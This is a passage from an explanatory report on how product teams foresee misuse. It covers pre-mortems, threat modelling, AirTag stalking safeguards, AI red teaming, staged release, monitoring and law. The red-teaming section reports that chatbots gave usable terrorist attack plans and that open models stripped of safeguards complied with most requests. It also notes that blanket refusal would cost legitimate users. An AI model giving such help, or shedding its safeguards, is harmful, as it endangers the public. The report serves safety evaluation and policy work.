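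With Blip, the participants added new items about 40% faster than they had by searching, even though they had already listed the easy ones. Their lists also became more varied. An expert on social media realized they had "totally missed" how easily governments could misuse it to censor people by deleting controversial topics.

The study's main weakness is that participants were reading a list of harms while writing their own, so copying an item from a card would have raised the count as much as working out a new one. Everyone also used Blip last, so the study can't show what they would have found in another ten minutes with some other source. The researchers recruited the nine participants partly through personal connections, and two of them already worked on ethical questions or security.

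In a second study, six doctoral students used Blip to look for harms relevant to their own projects. They saved an average of 7.67 articles in about 13 minutes. Four of the six agreed that Blip was useful for considering their project's consequences, and three said they would use it for future projects. The rest were neutral on each question. One student, who was developing a heart monitor, saved summaries about wrist devices that become inaccurate when people move. This is useful to know, but it is a technical fault, and model cards already describe many of those.

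Rao and colleagues describe several other tools, which differ mainly in where their suggestions come from:

- AHA! presents short fictional scenes in which an AI system harms someone. Language models or paid online workers supply the harms.
- Farsight works while a developer is building a prototype. It shows news about related incidents and helps the developer explore possible risks and the people they might affect.
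- RiskRAG (2025) retrieves risks from other models' cards and from the AI Incident Database. It also uses ExploreGen, a program that generates possible uses of an AI system and rates how risky each would be under European law.
- CardGen fills in missing sections of a model card, including the one on risks, from research papers and the project's code pages.

A tool's source material affects which misusers a developer hears about. Model cards seldom mention malicious use, so a tool that relied on them would seldom mention it either. RiskRAG's use of incidents should partly correct this. Tools based on news will miss new kinds of misuse until they are reported, but they can still identify them before experts do. Sexual deepfakes existed a year before the London workshop, and a few cards about their victims might have changed the workshop's ranking.

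Scenes written by a language model could in principle describe harms that have not happened yet. Pang and colleagues preferred real articles because earlier attempts to generate consequences had given rather generic results, but those attempts used models now several generations old. CardGen could automatically complete the tens of thousands of cards that still contain only Hugging Face's template, but the risk is that their developers might never read the result.

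### From lists to designs

Adam Shostack, who led Microsoft's work on threat modelling, reduced the subject to four questions, repeated in *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020): what is the team building, what can go wrong, what will the team do about it, and did it do a good enough job? Most experiments go no further than the second question. A few also compare the lists of what could go wrong with real events, or look at what people did afterwards.

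*The premortem* describes the best comparison of predicted risks with real events. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Some teams did a pre-mortem and the others brainstormed. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which unexpected problems had later arisen.

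Expert judges rated the answers without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and more of the problems that had arisen unexpectedly in the original project. They also proposed better changes to the plan. Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a dissertation on the experiment, reports that the pre-mortem did better in three of its hypothesis tests.

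This is much stronger evidence than a count of reasons, though there were at most 25 teams, and some engineers may have known the torpedo's history. The problems were also malfunctions rather than misuse. Researchers could test foresight of misuse in the same way, by describing an old product as it looked before its launch and asking participants to predict who would do harm with it. The product would have to be obscure, because participants would already know how a famous one such as Facebook had been misused.

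Evidence on whether people change their plans is less encouraging. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 people in total, that did a pre-mortem early in a year-long video game project. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons they might fail and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was among the main reasons, yet surprisingly few teams made their games simpler.

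Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found something similar among 2,345 people who predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a pre-mortem became less confident, particularly compared with those who imagined success. But they were no more likely to act to improve their results, such as by doing research or revising a prediction. They also blamed more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. A product team could easily treat misusers the same way, as something outside its control. X and xAI, for example, blamed "adversarial users" for the images that people made with Grok.

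The most direct evidence on the idealized-user assumption is a side observation by Scandariato and colleagues. In the third year of their STRIDE study, the four teams wrote security requirements before and after the analysis. Before it, they showed a "very idealistic attitude" and did not consider that someone might exploit the system's own functions to get around its rules. All four assumed that the system could identify its users, although they had been instructed to deal with this.

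After the analysis, the teams wanted the system to prove its identity to customers, so that swindlers could not impersonate it. They asked for hard-to-guess passwords and monitoring of suspicious logins. Some wanted encryption to protect stored data from dishonest insiders. The teams' requirements changed after they had spent many hours thinking about attackers, but they had also had more practice by then, and no comparison group reconsidered its requirements without STRIDE. Scandariato and colleagues call these preliminary observations and recommend a full experiment.

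Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 20% of teams would protect people from the man with the key finder without prompting, and that 40% would do so after writing a misuse case. Researchers would need about 80 teams in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. To find out whether the changed designs also reduced actual misuse, they would need products with enough users to attract misusers.

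## Corrective practices in use and how well they work

Experiments mostly measure the lists that people write, but an organization also has to use its list to design a product and then find out whether the people it meant to protect are safer. Few companies publish anything about this work. The fullest public record is about Apple's AirTag, a tracking tag much like the hypothetical key finder.

### Writing and playing the harmful user

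Designers often write personas, fictional characters who stand for the people they expect to use a product. Without them, according to *User Personas Improve Social Sustainability* (2024), designers tend to rely too heavily on their own experience, as the founders of Amsterdam's Digital City did. An adversarial persona applies the same technique to someone who means harm. Before launch, the work goes roughly like this:

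1. The team describes a specific misuser, with a motive, a victim, and a certain amount of skill, time and money.
2. It goes through the product feature by feature and notes what would help that person.
3. Testers play the misuser on a working version, and do so again after the team adds each safeguard.
4. Someone with the power to delay the launch decides what to fix.

Without the last step, the testers may end up like the Chinese red team whose managers ordered the attacks to stop.

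*User Personas Improve Social Sustainability* reports an experiment in which personas led software developers to give antisocial features lower priority. However, a low-priority feature may still ship, and the result does not show that fewer people came to harm.

Vague personas are less useful. *How Technology Builders Can Reduce Unintended Harm in Digital Systems* (Hazenbush, 2025) warns that teams relying on generalized personas may overlook the situations in which their assumptions fail. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) used three personas to test chatbots: a typical adult, an adult at risk of self-harm, and an adult who intends harm but has no technical sophistication. The third persona fits many of the people who made sexual images with Grok, but it doesn't specify a victim or a particular aim. It left sophisticated misusers and bystanders for later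 versions of the benchmark.

AI companies' published policies vary just as much. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected every description of an attacker in twelve developers' frontier safety frameworks as of April 2026. Magic, a small AI company, described a malicious person with three months, $1 million and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker at all.

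The number of attempts that testers assume an attacker will make can change the result of a test. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time. An attacker who tries five times has about a 10% chance of getting one, while one who tries a hundred times has an 87% chance. Testers who have not decided how many attempts to assume can therefore report either figure.

Zhang proposes that developers specify six attributes of potential misusers: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. This would make tests easier to compare. But the list leaves out motive and how many such people there are, so it would not help a company notice a common misuse that takes little skill.

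### Threat modelling with people who have been targets

Partner abuse violates many of the assumptions of ordinary security work, because the attacker may share the victim's home, know her passwords and handle her phone. In *Please Unstalk Me*, Heinrich, Würsching and Hollick (2024) therefore built their threat model around the person at risk rather than the system, following a framework for intimate partner violence by Słupska and Tanczer. The attacker in their model is a stalker who wants lasting access to the victim's location without her noticing. Other researchers ask people at risk to help write the threat model, as Słupska and colleagues did with migrant domestic workers in a study cited in *SoK* (2023), a review of research on digital safety.

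In April 2021, Apple launched the AirTag, a tracker about the size of a coin. It has no GPS. Instead, it sends out a Bluetooth signal, and any nearby iPhone forwards that signal and the phone's own location to Apple's servers. Nearly a billion iPhones do this, so the owner can find a tag in most places where people go.

Apple designed the AirTag with stalking in mind from the start. A tag away from its owner for long enough made a sound when someone moved it, and iPhones warned people that an unknown tag was travelling with them. Apple's *An update on AirTag and unwanted tracking* (2022) says the company took the problem seriously in the design. But MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs quote internal documents in which Apple recognized that its safeguards would only "deter as opposed to prevent malicious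 use". Apple also acknowledged that it "should have consulted domestic abuse organizations" about its policy before shipping.

The plaintiffs chose those lines, and the second reads like hindsight, but the original design gives it some support. According to the lawsuits, potential victims at first received no notification for 72 hours. An abuser who lives with his victim comes back within range of the tag every night, which would presumably restart the 72-hour wait. People who work with abused partners would probably have spotted this problem quickly.

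| When | What changed | What remained difficult |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | AirTag launches with a sound and iPhone alerts | Long delay, and no automatic alerts on Android phones |
| Later | Apple offers an Android app that scans for tags | The victim has to suspect something first |
| 2022 | Apple announces a warning at set-up, a louder sound, earlier alerts and help in locating a tag | A stalker can remove the speaker |
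| May 2024 | Apple and Google introduce alerts that work across both kinds of phone | Some alerts come late or not at all |

Google (2024) dated the joint announcement of unwanted tracking alerts to 13 May. The alerts cover iPhones with iOS 17.5 and phones with Android 6.0 or newer, according to OODA Loop's *Unwanted Tracking Alerts Rolling Out to iOS, Android*.

*The Hidden Cost of Location Tracking* (Gerhardt and Fassl, 2025) describes a test of the improved system in which 50 people each carried somebody else's active AirTag. All 25 iPhone users received an alert, but only 14 of the 25 Android users did, though every phone was compatible and correctly set up. With groups this small, the true alert rate for Android could be from about 35% to 76%, which is still clearly worse than for iPhones.

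In one study, most alerts about an unknown tag arrived after the person carrying it had reached home. The delay is deliberate because a phone passes many harmless tags during the day, but a stalker may therefore learn the victim's address before the victim knows about the tag. In a second study, 19 people carried a disguised AirTag without knowing it. The alert said that a tag was "moving with you" but did not mention stalking, and some participants did not understand the danger. One suggested switching off the phone, which would not stop the tag.

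Apple received more than 40,000 reports of stalking with AirTags between April 2021 and April 2024, or about 1,100 a month, according to the lawsuits. In 2022, Apple described misuse as "rare". That could still be true, because AirTags are widely used and some of the reports may not be confirmed cases.

Public statistics could have helped Apple estimate the demand for tracking devices among stalkers. The Congressional Research Service's *Stalking Concerns Raised by Bluetooth Tracking Technologies* cites a survey estimate that 3.4 million people in the United States were stalked in 2019. Technology played a part in 80% of cases, and 14% of those victims said that somebody had tracked them with an electronic device. That comes to about 380,000 people, two years before the AirTag's release. Apple may not have had this survey before launch, but domestic abuse organizations already knew the problem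 well.

Better protection can also make tag owners who do nothing wrong easier to track. A stranger's phone can recognize a tag only if the tag keeps the same Bluetooth address for a while, but others can use that constant address to follow the owner. An AirTag changes its address every 15 minutes when near its owner and every 24 hours when separated. Tile, a competing brand, used an address that never changed, so a tag could identify its owner for years.

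A safeguard against one kind of misuser can help another kind. *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (2025) explains that tags in Tile's Anti-Theft mode do not show up in Tile's own scan for unwanted trackers. This hides the tags from thieves, but also from stalking victims. A team that writes only one adversarial persona will easily miss such conflicts.

Even a threat model built around victims has limits. Heinrich and colleagues excluded stalkers with the skill to modify a tag, but sellers on eBay have offered AirTags that are already silenced, so a stalker doesn't need that skill. The industry is still working out what its protections should cover. The *DULT Threat Model*, a draft from the internet standards body IETF, appeared in 2025, about four years after the AirTag.

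### Red teaming with outside experts

In red teaming with outside experts, a developer gives specialists access to a model, agrees with them on what they will try to make it do, fixes the problems they find and has them try again. Zhang points out that the results depend heavily on who takes part and what resources they have. For example, a virologist may not think of the questions a bomb-maker would ask.

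Two outside tests in 2026 found weaknesses that AI companies' own work had left in place. In one, Tech Against Terrorism sent almost 2,500 prompts to 27 leading models, and about a third of the answers would have given an attacker usable help, according to a summary in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026). *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that in November, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The plans included mass-casualty bombings in American cities.

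Neither result shows how often terrorists succeed with such help, and the first test used only single prompts. But former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, told Juelich in interviews that they had begun using AI years earlier.

An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI laboratories should take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire terrorism experts. The two tests support this. A June 2026 executive order directs US agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release, but the secret benchmark it calls for covers cyberattacks, as CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* explains.

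A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only terrorist requests, but historians, journalists and content moderators would lose a useful tool. Red teams therefore also need to test legitimate questions that resemble the dangerous ones, and should report how many of the legitimate questions the model refuses.

Passing such a test is also weaker evidence than failing it, because the tester may not have thought of the right question. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

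### A pre-mortem with predictions

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Stephen Casper, Juelich and others, 15 October 2026) examines which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. Most pre-mortems end in a list that nobody checks later, but this one ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur.

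To score these predictions fairly, somebody should define "major" and "AI-enabled" in advance and choose judges who had no part in writing the predictions. After an attack, the judges could mark each prediction right, wrong or impossible to determine. They should also score predictions by experts who did not do a pre-mortem, to see whether the pre-mortem helped.

The predictions are about how an attack would happen, not whether one will, so years without an attack would not be evidence for or against them. One attack would provide fairly little evidence. If each prediction had an even chance of being right and they were independent, seven or more of the nine would come true by luck about 9% of the time. But they are about the same event, so several could easily be right or wrong together. A good prediction may also fail because a developer read the paper and corrected a mistake.

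### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer first gives a product to a few people it has vetted, then to more customers through a service it controls, and only later, if at all, to everyone. The stages are useful only if the developer looks for misuse during each one and decides beforehand what would make it halt the release. OpenAI did some of this with GPT-2 in 2019, although it had few ways to detect misuse.

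In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected users access to its Mythos model because of its abilities in cyberattacks. Restricting access gives defenders time to fix software flaws, but only until others have a similar model. Zhang cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that models with public weights (the parameters anyone needs to run a model) trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Restricted access also favours large organizations that a developer already trusts over small companies and independent researchers.

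Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights, and that users can remove its safeguards with further training. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, open models without their safeguards complied with almost every request. A developer who plans to publish weights therefore has to do nearly all the work on misuse before release. Open models also let outsiders study AI and keep power over it from concentrating in a few companies, so Özcan and colleagues argue against treating the choice as simply open or closed.

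### Monitoring after launch

Monitoring corrects the threat model only if what a company learns reaches the people who design the product. A workable routine is to collect reports of misuse, investigate a sample, add each new kind of misuser to the threat model, change a safeguard and check whether the number of reports falls. AI companies' threat reports show that they collect and investigate reports of misuse, but outsiders can rarely see the later steps.

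Victims are often not customers, so a complaint form inside an app may never reach them, but researchers have found cases elsewhere. *Shortchanged* (2024) used consumer complaints to study financial abuse by partners. For *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), researchers hand-labelled 210 Reddit posts about abuse, sorted the misused technologies into eleven named categories, such as phone communications and tracking devices, and then had a language model label the remaining posts. People who post on Reddit are not typical of all victims, but a product team could use this method cheaply and without reading its own customers' messages.

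Most other monitoring means watching everyone to catch a few. A company can reduce the intrusion by checking requests automatically, keeping only the flagged ones, and deleting those after a fixed time. An employee will still sometimes read an innocent person's private request. Private messaging services may reasonably decide that this is too intrusive and rely on reports from recipients instead.

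A notification may alert an abuser who is watching a shared device, as Hazenbush notes, so the team should run the same abuse tests on its planned response as on the original product.

### Legal duties

Some laws now require companies to consider misuse. The EU AI Act makes developers of high-risk systems assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as of intended use. It defines such misuse as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, so a developer could not excuse itself by saying it had assumed all its customers would be well-intentioned.

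That duty does not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, they moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI inside regulated products such as toys and medical devices to 2 August 2028. They did not delay duties for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk. They also added new bans and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), expanded the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office.

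High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. A consumer image editor is probably not on that list, so the duty to foresee misuse would not cover it. The new ban on "nudification" tools is more relevant, but legislators added it only after Grok generated large numbers of such images.

Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where people share content. Companies must assess the risk that users will share illegal material, keep a record, and reassess before making a significant change to the design. Adding a button for editing other people's photographs, for example, deserves a new assessment. The reassessment could catch a harmful feature before launch, which an annual assessment would often miss.

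Enforcement has so far been slow, as the British regulator's long investigation of X shows. Companies can also meet reporting requirements without properly assessing their risks. X filed a risk report that left out Grok, and the European Commission provisionally thinks Meta named fraud as a risk without properly assessing it. A regulator could discourage token reports by asking for a dated estimate of each risk and the level at which the company would act, because it could later compare both with events.

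Lawsuits have also moved slowly. AirTag victims first sued in 2022, and in March 2026 a California judge refused to let them proceed as a class (Atkins, 2026, *Apple AirTag Plaintiffs Can't Get Class Cert. In Tracking Suit*). More than 30 people then filed separate cases. Apple had already made most of its changes by then, so the suits may yield compensation but can't have been the only reason for the redesign.

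### A worked example

Suppose a team is about to launch an image editor and expects one million users in its first year. It names three harmful users: a man who wants nude pictures of a colleague, a customer who fakes damage to goods to claim refunds, and a campaign volunteer who fakes scenes of a rival candidate. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Estimate for one year, without safeguards | Nude pictures | Refund fraud | Faked candidate |
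|---|---|---|---|
| Share who try | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| People who try | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Attempts each | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Success rate | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Expected successes | 8,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Harm per success | One person humiliated | $60 | Many voters misled |

The expected harm from refund fraud is $600,000. The other two harms have no obvious dollar value, and the team does not need to invent one. It decides that the 8,000 humiliating pictures are the most urgent problem, even though more fraud attempts succeed. It then chooses a safeguard against each misuser and a figure that would trigger a further change.

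| | Nude pictures | Refund fraud | Faked candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Refuse sexual edits of photographs of people | Hidden mark that shops can check | Human review of edits to candidates' faces |
| Success rate afterwards | 4% | 35% | 20% |
| Expected successes | 400 | 7,000 | 20 |
| Trigger | 5 reports from victims in a week | 30 reports from shops in a week | One fake with 10,000 views |
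| Change | Switch off editing of people's photographs | Limit edits on new accounts | Block edits of candidates until the election |

The hidden mark is the weakest safeguard, because a scammer can remove it and many shops will not check for it. It reduces the expected loss only to $420,000. Human review of candidates' faces will delay some harmless satire.

Refusing sexual edits works much better but affects many more innocent people. If honest users make 20 million edits a year and the filter wrongly refuses one in 200, it refuses 100,000 honest edits, including some by swimwear sellers and people with holiday photographs. It also stops 9,600 of the 10,000 harmful attempts. About 91% of its refusals fall on honest requests, and it refuses roughly 13 honest requests for every nude picture it prevents. The team might accept this, since a refusal is usually a brief annoyance, but it should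 offer an appeal to sellers whose edits the filter refuses every day.

The trigger is especially valuable because the number of people who will try is the least certain figure. If victims report one success in ten, the team should expect fewer than one report a week, and there would be only about a 6% chance of getting at least five in a single week at some point in a year. If ten times as many people tried as the team expected, the chance of at least five reports in any given week would be 88%. This assumes that victims report promptly and independently, and that they can do so without an account.

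The team should also decide before launch who may switch the feature off, so that an argument about engagement doesn't delay the shutdown when reports of misuse arrive. If the team had published the model's weights instead of running a service, it could not switch the feature off, and people who removed the filter could keep using the model no matter how many victims came forward.
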